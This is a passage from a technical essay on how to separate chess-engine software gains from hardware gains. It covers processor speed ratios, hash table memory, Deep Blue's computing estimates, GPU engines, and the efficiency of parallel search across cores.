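Crafty, by contrast, went from 30,000 nodes a second on a 133 MHz Pentium to 75,000 on a 200 MHz P6, as Hyatt recalled in another part of the 2010 thread. Per clock cycle, the P6 therefore did about 1.7 times as much work as the Pentium on Crafty, but only about two thirds as much on the 16-bit programs. If both sets of figures are right, the speedup from a single new generation of processor could differ between two programs by a factor of 2.5.

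This problem is especially serious for engines written in assembly language, such as Fritz, the old engine Christiano suggested. The programmer chooses each instruction by hand, so someone would have to rewrite the code to adapt it to a new chip, because recompiling cannot do so.

Dailey accepted that an old program is at a disadvantage on new hardware. He estimated that a recompiled Rebel would be between 100 and 200 times as fast on the i7 as on the Pentium, and at one point thought 200 was closer to the truth. Hyatt considered the unmodified file the wrong benchmark. They were answering different questions. Measuring how much hardware has improved for chess requires recompiling the engine, but if the old file is going to play the match, its thinking time should be converted with that file's own speed ratio, even if the file makes poor use of the new chip.

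A modern engine can be just as poorly suited to an old chip. *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* reports that Stockfish 6 ran at about 1,000 nodes a second on a 33 MHz 386, 2,000 on a 33 MHz 486 and 6,000 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Getting it to run was difficult because the source code needs a recent compiler, and recent compilers tend to produce programs that old machines can't run. One contributor found that switching off the newer instructions was not enough and that older compilers gave more compatible results. He eventually gave up trying to combine modern optimization with very old hardware. An engine written for the Pentium today could probably exceed 6,000 nodes a second. If so, the speed ratio between a new processor and the Pentium is higher for Stockfish than it would be for a modern engine that suited both machines.

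### What unequal ratios do to the result

Suppose that in Christiano's match on old hardware, the new engine needs 1/k as much computing as the old one to play equally well. If the old engine thinks for a time T per move, the new engine needs only T / k.

Suppose that the experimenter runs both engines on a modern machine instead. Let s_old be the speed ratio for the old engine and s_new the speed ratio for the new one. To do the same searches as before, the old engine now needs T / s_old and the new engine T / (k × s_new). The experimenter divides one time by the other:

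measured ratio = (T / s_old) / (T / (k × s_new)) = k × s_new / s_old.

Suppose the old engine takes T = 180 seconds on the old machine, and the new engine can match it there k = 50 times faster, in 3.6 seconds. If the modern machine speeds up the old engine by a factor of s_old = 200 and the new engine by s_new = 400, the old engine needs 0.9 seconds and the new one 0.009. The ratio measured on the modern machine is then 100, twice the true software gain of 50.

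An error that affects both engines equally cancels out. Suppose the modern machine is really 200 times as fast for both, but the experimenter believes it is 300 times. The old engine then gets 0.6 seconds instead of 0.9, equivalent to 120 seconds on the old machine instead of 180. The new engine needs a fiftieth of the old engine's time in either case, so the measured ratio is still 50. This assumes that k is the same at 120 seconds as at 180. The matches between Stockfish 17 and 14 suggest that such a factor can change with thinking time, so a large shared error could still have some effect.

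If a new processor speeds up two engines by different factors, measuring the machine's speed with another program, however carefully, doesn't correct for this difference. If a new engine gained as much from modern hardware as Crafty did, and an old one as little as Rebel, a true software gain of 50 would appear to be 117. Longer words, vector instructions and better-fitting code all tend to raise s_new above s_old, which exaggerates the gain. Memory delay can have the opposite effect if the new engine uses memory more heavily.

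The excess speedup is part of what Christiano calls adaptation to new computers, in this case to the processor's design as well as its speed. It belongs in the new-hardware match, where both engines are supposed to run on the modern machine and their times need no conversion. Including it in the old-hardware match credits software with a gain that a 1995 computer could not have used.

Experimenters often run only the new engine and take the old engine's strength from a rating list whose games were played on old hardware. They then convert the new engine's thinking time using a general speed ratio, s_used, from a benchmark. By the same reasoning, the result is k × s_new / s_used. No error cancels here, not even one in the machine's overall speed.

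### Two engines on two machines

Christiano proposed a way to deal with this in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He asked for the nodes per second of both engines on both the old and new machines, and for four graphs of Elo against nodes per move, one for each engine with each machine's memory. He wrote that the ideal year to study would be one from which both an engine and a representative computer survive.

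These made-up speeds, in nodes per second, fit the example above:

| | Old machine | New machine | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 50,000 | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| New engine | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 400 |

Suppose the graphs show that the old engine needs 9 million nodes per move to reach a certain strength and the new engine needs 18,000. The node counts differ by a factor of 500, but the new engine takes longer per node. On the old machine, the old engine searches 50,000 nodes per second and the new one 5,000, so they need 180 seconds and 3.6 seconds per move, which gives k = 50. With the engines' speeds on the new machine, the same calculation gives k = 100. The games for the graphs can all be played on a modern computer, and the old machine only has to run each engine long enough to measure its speed.

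Christiano allowed for other units if nodes per move turned out to be a poor measure. He stressed that the computing work should be proportional to the measurement. This requires an engine's speed to stay about the same throughout a game, so the experimenter should average the speed over many typical positions.

In reply, hippke liked the plan but described it as four ratings, one for each pairing of a 1997 or 2021 engine with a 1997 or 2021 PC. These would show how many Elo points each change of engine or machine is worth. They would not give k, which depends on how strength rises with thinking time, not just on strength at two points.

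An old engine's speed can be hard to measure because its search time may vary between identical runs. For the 2010 discussion, Torrecillas had Chess Genius 3 search one position to a fixed depth on a real 100 MHz Pentium. Five runs took between 12 minutes 13 seconds and 16 minutes 46 seconds, and the engine did not always choose the same line of play. Hyatt suspected a fault, since a single-core search to a fixed depth should be identical every time. Dailey saw the same behaviour on his own machine and thought it was a characteristic of Genius. For an engine like this, the experimenter has to average several runs, or this variation alone could put a speed ratio off by more than a third.

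### How much memory to allow

An engine with a small hash table overwrites stored results and has to search some positions again. It may still visit as many nodes per second, but it needs to visit more of them. Christiano therefore asked for separate graphs at old and new memory sizes, suspecting that memory might be an important part of adaptation. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke called the influence of memory "very small", only a few Elo points for Stockfish.

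How much a larger hash table helps depends on how full the table gets. In *Hash experiment*, fastgm found little difference between 128 MB and 2,048 MB for the engine Komodo Dragon at 2 minutes per game plus 1 second per move. In *Effect of the Hash Table size*, Laskos tested a much smaller table and found a larger effect. An engine took 53 minutes to search 100 positions to a fixed depth with 4 MB, but 32.5 minutes with 256 MB. He estimated that once the table is full, each doubling of its size is worth about 11 Elo.

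The Stockfish developers measured the loss in games at two speeds. Each column gives Elo relative to the largest table they tried at that speed.

| Hash table | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 240 s + 2.4 s per move |
|---|---|---|
| 256 MB | – | 0 |
| 64 MB | 0 | −1 |
| 16 MB | +1 | −21 |
| 8 MB | −11 | −32 |
| 4 MB | −22 | −52 |
| 1 MB | −48 | −95 |

The uncertainties are about 10 Elo in the faster games and 6 in the slower ones. Stockfish advises users to keep the table less than 30% full on average.

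The faster games are a fair guide to 1995 conditions because they involve a similar number of nodes per move. Stockfish developers assume roughly a million nodes a second for such tests, or between one and two million nodes per move. At 6,000 nodes a second, Stockfish on the 75 MHz Pentium would search about 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, a typical tournament allowance per move. A home computer in 1995 often had 8 or 16 MB of memory, enough for a table of perhaps 4 MB. According to the developers' results, a table that small would make Stockfish around 20 Elo weaker than a very large one. At 73 Elo per doubling of time, that is equivalent to running about 1.2 times slower.

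In the old-hardware match, the new engine would lose even less from a small hash table, because it gets only a fraction of the old machine's time. If it needs a fiftieth of that time, it will search about 20,000 nodes per move, and even a 1 MB table holds roughly 100,000 Stockfish positions. So hippke's view seems right for this match, unless the table is extremely small. Torrecillas gave Genius only 384 KB, and another contributor warned that this would weaken it.

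In the new-hardware match, however, the old engine may get thousands of times its original computation. hippke found that Rebel 6 accepts hash tables from 2 MB to 512 MB, and a search with that much computation would fill even the largest table many times over. The experimenter should give the old engine as much memory as it can use, then repeat some games with less to see how much the limit matters. Any remaining handicap is part of the old engine's lack of adaptation to new hardware, which this match is meant to include.

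An old computer can also have too little memory to run an engine at all. In the discussion of Stockfish on old machines, one programmer found that the neural network file of Stockfish 12 would have fit on a 486's hard disk, since disks of 40 MB or more were typical in the early 1990s. But he thought that most 486 machines could not have run the engine, because it needed at least 32 MB of memory, though some unusual ones could take 256 MB. An experimenter who only slows down a modern computer will not notice this limit, and may wrongly conclude that a 1995 home computer could have run the engine.

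## Why compare only consumer microprocessors?

Even moving from one ordinary PC processor to another can speed up different engines by different factors. Supercomputers, chess chips and graphics processors make the comparison much harder, and Christiano expected it to be easier without them. He didn't argue this at length, but there are good reasons for the restriction.

### Deep Blue's speed in instructions

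Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the best-known example of special-purpose chess hardware. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, most running at 120 MHz, and 480 chess chips, 16 to each processor. In a search 12 half-moves deep, one processor searched the first four half-moves, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the rest. The general-purpose processors handled less than 1% of the positions.

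Deep Blue's chess chips did not execute ordinary instructions, so their designer had to estimate how many instructions they replaced. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, put the number at up to 40,000 per position. One chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, making it equivalent to a computer executing about 100 billion instructions a second.

Hsu also gave lower figures. The slides of his 1998 conference talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, rate a chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. Fotland (1998), in *Deep Blue chip talk*, heard him say about 10,000. The number of positions is uncertain too. Hsu gave the sustained speed of the whole system as 200 million a second, but Campbell and colleagues report an average of 126 million for the longer searches in the Kasparov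 match. Multiplying these figures gives a wide range for Deep Blue's speed, in instructions per second:

| Positions per second | At 10,000 instructions each | At 40,000 instructions each |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million (match average) | 1.3 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 200 million (Hsu's sustained speed) | 2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 1 billion (theoretical peak) | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |

Even without the theoretical peak, the highest figure is six times the lowest.

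In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions a second. He did not show the calculation, but at 200 million positions a second the rating implies 15,000 instructions per position, which is within Hsu's range. In his chart *AI's Sudden Boil*, he gave a special-purpose chess machine the rating of the smallest general-purpose computer that could emulate it. For any task other than chess, he rated Deep Blue at 1,000 MIPS, 3,000 times less.

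Emulation is a doubtful standard, because a programmer would not copy what the chip did. The chip worked out every possible move at once to pick one, which Hsu said would be unacceptable in software. Its evaluation could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, and adding more hardly affected its speed. In a software engine each feature takes time, so the programmer has to leave many out. But the chips had no hash table, so they repeated work that a software engine would have avoided.

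In early 1997, a hardware fault slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so that it searched about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs on such a PC and won them all. Measured in positions, the two sides had about equal computing power. At 40,000 instructions per position, however, the chip was doing the work of at least 5.6 billion instructions a second, or 31 for every clock cycle of the PC. According to Fotland, Hsu credited the result to his team's efforts to avoid the typical weaknesses of chess programs. If Hsu was right, part of what the instruction estimate counts as computing was better chess knowledge.

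Other measures give very different answers. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2* says the chip had a quarter as many transistors as a Pentium II. By transistor count, Deep Blue's 480 chips equal 120 Pentium IIs. But Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rates a 1997 personal computer at just over 100 MIPS, which would make Deep Blue equal to almost 30,000 of them.

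The builders of chess machines had little need to settle such questions because, as Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, they measured success by victories over the best human players, not by standard hardware benchmarks. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke used the 1997 match only as a standard of play, so he had to compare PCs with each other but not with Deep Blue. He estimated that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor from 1994.

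### Price and the choice of a typical machine

The speed of a supercomputer depends on how much its owner spends. Hsu wrote that IBM had already built a version of Deep Blue's host computer with more than 4,000 processors, and that with enough money someone could build a chess machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without improving the chips.

Christiano did not want to compare an engine on a very expensive old machine with one on a cheap modern machine. This would understate hardware progress, because the modern machine would also cost much less. This could happen in chess, where *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the cost of the computers used peaked with Deep Blue and has fallen since.

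hippke, who is an astronomer, dealt with this by considering only processors that cost less than $1,000. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he asked whether 1997 should mean a computer with two 200 MHz Pentium Pros or one with a single 200 MHz Pentium MMX, and decided to use good processors of the time "without going overboard". For a later comparison, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he chose an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 and an AMD 5950X for 2021. Using all their cores, they ran Stockfish at 10 and 78 million nodes a second.

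A price cap rules out Deep Blue but still leaves many processors to choose from. It also becomes stricter over time unless adjusted for inflation. A cap on the processor's price alone excludes the cost of memory and the rest of the computer.

The choice of year matters even more. Moravec's figures for personal computers rise from 10 MIPS in 1993 to 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, a factor of about 1.8 a year. Choosing a machine typical of 1996 instead of 1995 would use up nearly all of the factor of two that Christiano hoped for. In his 2020 experiment, hippke allowed for errors of up to two years in matching processors to dates, which at this rate is a factor of three. The experimenter can avoid the problem by naming a particular processor, such as the 90 MHz Pentium that Fritz used, and making no claim about the average computer of that year.

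Rating lists also have to choose a typical machine. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984, using standard hardware that it replaces from time to time. In 2008, the top rating on its list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes researcher Katja Grace's explanation that some programs had moved from a 1.2 GHz AMD Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600 with 2 GB, just as a much stronger version of the engine Rybka took first place. Other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less, about the amount the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time. So the jump came partly from better software and partly from the association's decision to change hardware when it did.

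### The same code on old and new processors

Most home computers since the late 1980s have used x86 processors, a family that began with Intel's 8086. Newer x86 processors can run most programs written for older ones, so an experimenter can measure a speed ratio by timing the same program on a 1995 Pentium and on a current processor. Deep Blue can't be compared this way because it used special chess chips, whose circuits can't be run as a program on another computer.

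This compatibility works in only one direction, which is why Stockfish was so hard to get running on a 486. Operating systems can also limit it. hippke got Fritz 5, from 1998, to run on a modern version of Windows only "with some headache". He also noted that a 32-bit processor can use at most 4 GB of memory, which rules out some large modern programs regardless of speed.

### The machines that programmers had in mind

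Christiano wanted each engine to run on a typical machine of its time, meaning the kind its developers mostly targeted. This avoids penalising an engine for code poorly suited to the chip. The choice of machine is easy for 1995, since more than half of the entrants in the world championship used the same Pentium as Fritz.

For a modern engine, this criterion fits servers above the price cap as well as desktop computers. Programmers want to win competitions such as TCEC, whose 88-core server is far beyond any home budget. But as hippke explained, they do most of their testing in very fast games, about 30 seconds per player for Stockfish, because every change takes thousands of games to test. A desktop computer is fast enough for such games, so Stockfish's developers have tuned the engine for desktops too.

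### Consumer chips that are still hard to compare

The Swedish rating list began in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 6502 processor running at 4 MHz. The 6502 was a cheap consumer microprocessor, and it or a close relative powered many home computers of the time, including the Apple II and the Commodore 64. Programmers wrote chess engines especially for it, but no modern PC engine will run on it, because it belongs to a different family from the PC's processors, handles only 8 bits at a time and can address just 64 KB of memory without special tricks. An experimenter could compile a small calculation for both kinds of processor and compare the times, but the result would be a poor guide to how fast Stockfish would run on a machine that doesn't have enough memory to hold it. The oldest Stockfish speed that hippke collected comes from a 33 MHz 386,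 a 32-bit PC processor that he dated to 1989, and a comparison that includes a modern engine can hardly go back much further.

Graphics processors are consumer products too, but unlike ordinary processors, they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits large neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, depends on a graphics processor. It lost the TCEC Season 14 final to Stockfish by only 49½–50½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. An early tester reported in *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC* that he got barely 20% of the usual performance without a graphics card.

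Players who wanted a fair match between the two kinds of engine soon needed a conversion. JohnW (2020), in *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?*, asked whether his Intel i7-6700K was a match for his Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, and got the answer that people use the "Leela ratio":

Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's nodes per second) / (Stockfish's nodes per second).

The Leela ratio assigns a value of 1 to the hardware used when AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 while searching 875 times fewer positions a second. The ratio is also 1 if Leela searches 40,000 nodes a second and Stockfish searches 35 million. But this only reproduces the conditions of one match, and nobody had shown that those were equal. Dietrich Kappe invented the ratio to discourage tests that pitted a strong graphics card against a single processor core. He came to regret the name and called the formula "naive and outdated" in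 *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, a discussion that corres (2019) started. Kai Laskos added that the ratio changes with the time control and the size of the engine's cache, even on the same hardware.

Another contributor to that discussion wanted instead to compare the cost of a computer that has a cheap processor and an expensive graphics card with the cost of one that has an expensive processor and a cheap card. He admitted that the answer would change with time and place. In *about the term of equal hardware* (2019), Uri Blass suggested timing a specific chess task on each machine with the best possible software. That would be a sound definition, but nobody knows what the best possible software is, and Christiano's experiment is supposed to measure software progress.

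Leela's apparent strength can depend on the hardware it runs on. Uski, in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, noted that Leela placed fifth in the Chess.com computer championship but runs ten times as fast at TCEC. According to a reply to Steve in *Leela Hardware Question*, with eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, as at TCEC, the CPU limits Leela's speed rather than the cards.

Leela can also run entirely on an ordinary processor. hippke estimated that it would reach about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need about half as much computing to reach the same rating. The comparison is therefore possible, but it uses a kind of machine that Leela's developers did not design for. The comparison also ignores memory. The early tester put the size of Leela's network at over 80 MB, several times the memory of a typical home computer in the mid-1990s.

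Some current PC chips combine different kinds of processor. The i9-14900K has eight fast cores and 16 slower, power-saving cores that run at no more than 4.4 GHz, so the Stockfish measurements at 5.7 GHz must have come from a fast core. The lower clock rate of a slow core would alone reduce the speed ratio by a factor of 1.3, and a slow core also does less work per cycle. Many recent chips also contain a neural accelerator, a separate unit for neural-network arithmetic. Stockfish runs its network on the ordinary cores, but an engine that used the accelerator would bring the graphics-processor problem into a single consumer chip. The experimenter should therefore specify the type of core as well as the model of the chip.

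### Putting unlike machines on one scale

Thompson and colleagues did compare very different chess computers. They collected data on programs from 1957 to 2019, from sources that cover Deep Blue, Leela and AlphaZero as well as PC engines. For the other fields they studied, they mostly measured computing in arithmetic operations per second, but for chess they used positions per second. Across 31 observations, they fitted the line

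Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second),

so a program that searches ten times as many positions should be 242 points stronger. They attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing power.

This scale has the usual faults of node counts, and it also treats speed gained through better programming as extra computing power. It can fail badly for programs that search in very different ways. Stockfish 8 searched 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero, so the line predicts that AlphaZero would be about 710 points weaker, but AlphaZero won.

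Programs are typically 180 Elo from the line, which corresponds to a factor of 5.5 in positions per second at the line's slope. That factor reflects differences in software and errors in the ratings as well as the error of the unit, but it is much larger than Christiano's factor of two.

The high correlation is also less informative than it looks, because computing power and software both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the changes from one observation to the next. In that test, a tenfold increase in chess positions per second was associated with a gain of only 93 points (standard error 55), and changes in positions per second explained 3% of the variation. The data are good enough to show a long-term trend, but not to convert one machine's computing into another's.

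### What the restriction leaves out

A history of chess on home computers omits most of the strongest machines of the 1980s and 1990s. Hsu's list of the leading programs before Deep Blue includes Belle and Hitech, which used special chess hardware, and Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer. Such a history also omits progress in designing chess hardware. Hsu thought a new design and a newer manufacturing process could raise the speed of a chess chip from about 2 million positions a second to 30 million.

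A speed ratio between two processors also leaves out the computing used to develop an engine before the game. One commenter on Christiano's proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, objected that it needed to account for neural network training. He wrote that the Go engine KataGo can beat old programs while running on a single processor core and looking hardly any moves ahead, but that training such a network on 20-year-old home computers would be implausible. A 1995 processor might have been fast enough to run a small network that nobody in 1995 had the computing power to train.

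## Why run each engine on a single core?

A home computer in 1995 had one processor with one core. A desktop processor today may have 16 or more cores, and Stockfish can use them all at once. Christiano preferred one processor for the old-hardware match. Using a single core on the modern machine too makes the computing work much easier to compare, mainly because doubling the cores rarely doubles the useful chess work.

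### How cores share a search

An engine saves much time by skipping replies that can no longer matter. Suppose it has found that its first move leads to an even game. It then tries a second move and finds that one reply wins a knight for the opponent. The second move is already worse than the first, so the engine drops it without examining the other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta search, and it needs the score of the first move. If two cores start on the two moves at the same time, the second core doesn't have that score yet and examines replies that a single core would have skipped.

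*Othello is Solved* (2023) describes alpha-beta as a sequential algorithm that gains little from naive attempts to divide it. The programmer flok demonstrated this by accident with the engine DeepBrutePos, whose threads (streams of instructions that can run on different cores) did not share their scores. In his test on one position, going from one thread to two raised the speed from 16,600 to 32,300 nodes a second. But the engine searched almost seven times as many nodes to reach the same depth, so it took 62 seconds instead of 18.

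Good engines waste far less work when they use several cores. In the "Young Brothers Wait" method, one core searches the first move, which is usually the best, before the other cores help search the remaining moves. In "Lazy SMP", every core searches the whole position, and the cores share results through the hash table. Stockfish switched from Young Brothers Wait to Lazy SMP in version 7, according to its release notes.

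### Time to depth

Nodes per second is a poor measure of the benefit because it includes the wasted nodes. A better one is the time an engine needs to reach a fixed depth. The speedup is the time on one core divided by the time on several. Since the time equals the number of nodes divided by the nodes per second,

speedup = (increase in nodes per second) / (increase in nodes searched).

Hyatt, in *parallel search speedup/overhead*, measured all three quantities for Crafty on 500 positions from grandmaster games, repeating each multi-core run eight times:

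| Cores | Nodes per second | Nodes searched | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 1.35 | 4.8 |

With eight cores, Crafty lost some speed because the cores competed for memory, and then lost more because it searched 35% more nodes.

Hyatt's earlier program, Cray Blitz, did better on a supercomputer. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Dynamic Tree Splitting* gives its average speedups as 2.0, 3.7, 6.6 and 11.1 on 2, 4, 8 and 16 processors. The 24 test positions all came from one game, and the speedup on 16 processors ranged from 6.0 to 15.3. Another programmer, Vincent Diepeveen, attacked these results in 2002. Hyatt (2004), in *Let's talk about fraud*, replied that he had calculated the speedups from real running times, but that a disk crash had destroyed the logs. He said that when a referee asked for times and node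 counts, he calculated them from the speedups. If his account is right, the speedups are sound, but the published node counts are not an independent check on them.

The speedup also tends to increase with search time, because deeper searches have more work that can be done in parallel. Hyatt, in *parallel search speed measurement*, found that Crafty on 20 cores was about 11 times as fast as on one in searches of up to 5 or 30 seconds, but 16 times as fast in searches of up to 3 minutes. Robinson (1995), in *Speedup Measurements*, reports the same tendency for a research program that ran 101 times as fast on 256 processors at tournament speed.

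### Elo at equal time

Time to depth works well for Crafty but not for Stockfish. In *Time to depth concerns* (August 2016), Bicknell ran Stockfish on a 24-core computer. The speed rose from 1.1 million nodes a second on one thread to about 25 million on 24, but the time to reach depth 34 fell only from about 2,180 seconds to an average of 669, a speedup of 3.3. He had expected a speedup of about ten.

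Other contributors answered that this was normal for Lazy SMP. The extra cores make the search wider at a given depth, so it includes moves that a single core would have dropped, and some of those moves matter. Hyatt objected that a programmer could widen a single-core search just as easily if that helped.

Games can measure how much the extra nodes improve play. In *Stockfish 8*, fastgm played 3,000 games between Stockfish on one thread and Stockfish on four threads with a quarter of the time. The single thread scored 52.6%, a lead of 18 Elo. The four-thread search was almost as good even though it averaged only 26.3 half-moves deep, compared with 28.6 for the single thread.

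Laskos converted this result into a speedup using tests of a different engine, Komodo, in which quadrupling the time gained about 194 Elo. If the same holds for Stockfish, 18 Elo is about 9% of the gain from quadrupling the time, and the speedup on four threads is 4^0.907, or 3.52. A similar match gave a speedup of 1.91 on two threads. But when Laskos used a set of difficult test positions instead of games, he got a speedup of only 2.4 for a development version of Stockfish on four cores, and he couldn't explain why it was so low.

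In tests by Stockfish developers, eight times as much thinking time was worth 218 Elo, and eight threads were worth 179. The developers call this roughly 82% efficiency, but that figure compares Elo gains rather than amounts of computing. If each doubling of time is worth the same Elo, eight threads are equivalent to 82% of three doublings. That is a speedup of about 5.5, or 69% of the ideal eightfold speedup. The true figure is probably a little lower, because later doublings tend to be worth less.

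The Stockfish developers also tested how many more nodes the engine needs with multiple threads to play as well as it does with one. With 64 threads, it needed about twice as many in fast games, an efficiency of 50%. The loss was smaller in longer games. In what they called "a leap of faith", the developers extrapolated to the long games of TCEC and estimated an efficiency of 80% or more even with over 300 threads, provided that the node rate rises in proportion to the number of threads. Because the loss depends on the engine, the number of cores and the time control, no standard correction can remove it.

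Engines that don't use alpha-beta have a similar problem. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) examines Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, in which the results so far determine which line to explore next. An engine that explores several lines at once must choose each one before it has the results of the others. Each doubling of the number of lines explored at once lowered playing strength by an estimated 6.4 Elo, with an uncertainty of 4.7.

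### Repeatability

On one core, Stockfish does exactly the same search every time if it starts from the same state and stops at a fixed depth. With several threads, small timing differences change which results are in the hash table when another thread reads it. That changes what the thread searches, which changes the table again. The documentation for *706.stockfish_r*, the chess benchmark in SPEC CPU 2026, says that this divergence "isn't bounded" and that no leading engine can reasonably avoid it. The benchmark has to be deterministic, so it always runs on one thread.

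Bicknell's two single-thread runs took 2,175 and 2,187 seconds. His ten runs on 24 threads took between 337 and 1,052 seconds, with a standard deviation of about a third of the average. With that much variation, it would take about 40 runs to find the average time for this one position to within about 5%.

Much of the variation in a parallel search averages out over many positions. Hyatt's eight runs of 500 positions on eight cores differed by less than 3% in total time. An experimenter can get a usable average this way, but loses the simple check that both machines searched the same number of nodes.

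Running each engine on a single core also makes testing faster, which matters when there are tens of thousands of games to play. Hyatt pointed out in the discussion with Bicknell that a 20-core computer can play 20 single-core games in the time it takes to play one game that uses every core. He once had a cluster of 70 computers with eight cores each, and always chose to run 560 games at once instead of 70.

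### Old engines and all-core speeds

In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke wrote that almost all engines before about 1996 either could not use several processors or used them very inefficiently. The exceptions include the supercomputer programs Cray Blitz and Star Socrates. If an engine like Rebel runs on a 16-core computer, 15 of the cores are idle, and a speed ratio that includes them would greatly overstate the engine's speedup.

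Published speeds often combine the work of several cores. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke called the rise from 10 to 78 million nodes a second between his 2013 Intel chip and his 2021 AMD chip "a compute factor of 8x". The Intel chip has four cores and the AMD chip has 16, so the speed per core only about doubled, from 2.5 to 4.9 million nodes a second. For a single-core engine, the factor of eight is about four times too high.

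A factor of eight is probably too high even for an engine that uses every core. hippke represented the newer chip by giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much thinking time, which leaves out the efficiency an engine loses when it splits its search across cores. Laskos projected a speedup of 9.55 on 16 threads from the results for two and four. Going from four cores, where the speedup is 3.52, to 16 would then multiply the useful work by 9.55 / 3.52 = 2.7 instead of 4, and the newer chip would do about 5.3 times as much useful work as the older one.

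The same problem affects hippke's figure of 36.8 million nodes per move for a rating list, because it is based on a speed close to what the same Intel chip reaches with all four cores. If an engine had only one core in those games, it would have searched roughly a quarter as many nodes.

Dividing an all-core speed by the number of cores gives only a rough estimate of single-core speed. In a 2014 blog post, Oracle tried a similar calculation with scores from a SPEC benchmark program. One server scored 41 with a single copy of the program and 894 with 96 copies running at once. Dividing 894 by 96 gives 9.3, less than a quarter of the single-copy score. On two other servers, the same calculation gave 31% and 64% of the single-copy score. Copies running at once share caches and access to memory, and several may run on the same core. Bakhvalov (2024) cites an efficiency of 40–70% for copies of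 ordinary programs, even though the copies never have to wait for each other's results.

The figures of 2.5 and 4.9 million nodes a second are therefore probably lower than each chip's speed with only one core in use, perhaps by different amounts. The experimenter should measure that speed directly by running the engine on one thread on each machine. Even a benchmark described as single-threaded needs checking, because some compilers automatically spread parts of SPEC's programs across several cores.

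### Keeping the clock steady

A 90 MHz Pentium ran at a constant 90 MHz, but a modern processor changes its clock rate with its load and temperature. It usually runs fastest when only one or two cores are busy. The Xeon processors in *Structured Parallel Programming for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017), for example, had a normal clock rate of 2.4 GHz and a maximum of 3.2 GHz.

A drop in clock rate when more cores are busy can easily distort a chess experiment. Suppose the experimenter measures an engine's speed on an otherwise idle computer at 3.2 GHz, then plays a game on every core at 2.4 GHz. The engine will get a quarter less computing per move than intended. The slower clock can also look like a loss from parallel search, as a contributor to *Elo gain by core doubling* noted about AMD processors.

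Bicknell kept the clock at 3.00 GHz during his single-thread tests by running Komodo on 20 threads in the background. But a background program competes with the tested engine for memory and cache. It is simpler to turn off the automatic clock speed increase in the computer's settings, or to measure the engine's speed while the other cores are playing games, as they will in the match. Bicknell also turned off hyper-threading, which lets two threads share one core. With it on, two games may run on the same core and slow each other down while another core is idle.

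### Counting the extra cores separately

A single-core comparison leaves out much of the speed that home computers have gained. Since clock rates levelled off, manufacturers have added cores instead. Between hippke's two chips, the node rate doubled almost three times, and two of those doublings came from having more cores. An estimate of how much better hardware has helped chess engines needs to include the added cores.

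The experimenter can do so by reporting the cores as a separate factor:

total speedup = (speed ratio for one core) × (number of cores) × (parallel efficiency).

Parallel efficiency is the measured speedup from using all the cores instead of one, divided by the number of cores. If one new core is 300 times as fast as the old processor, and the new chip has 16 cores with an efficiency of 60%, the whole chip is 300 × 16 × 0.6 = 2,880 times as fast. Leaving out the efficiency would give 4,800. For an engine that can't search in parallel, the figure stays at 300.

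Keeping the factors apart also matters because parallel efficiency depends partly on software. Hyatt tried three methods of dividing the search on the same 16-processor Cray, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists their average speedups as 4.6, 6.0 and 11.1. The best method got more than twice as much useful work from the same hardware as the worst.

Stockfish is still improving in this way. In December 2025, its developers let threads share a table of corrections to the engine's evaluations, so each thread can use the others' corrections. According to the test results in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025), the change made almost no difference over 83,200 games on one thread but added about 11 Elo with 256 threads. A single-core match can't detect improvements like this, which are examples of software adapting to bigger computers, Christiano's third factor.

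Multi-core efficiency matters in the new-hardware match on the 88-core TCEC server. If Stockfish's efficiency there was 80%, as its developers' extrapolation suggests, the server did the work of about 70 cores running separately. One core would need about 140 hours to match the server's two hours of thinking time, so the experimenter would have to measure the efficiency in separate, shorter tests.

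## How can simple benchmark programs calibrate two processors?

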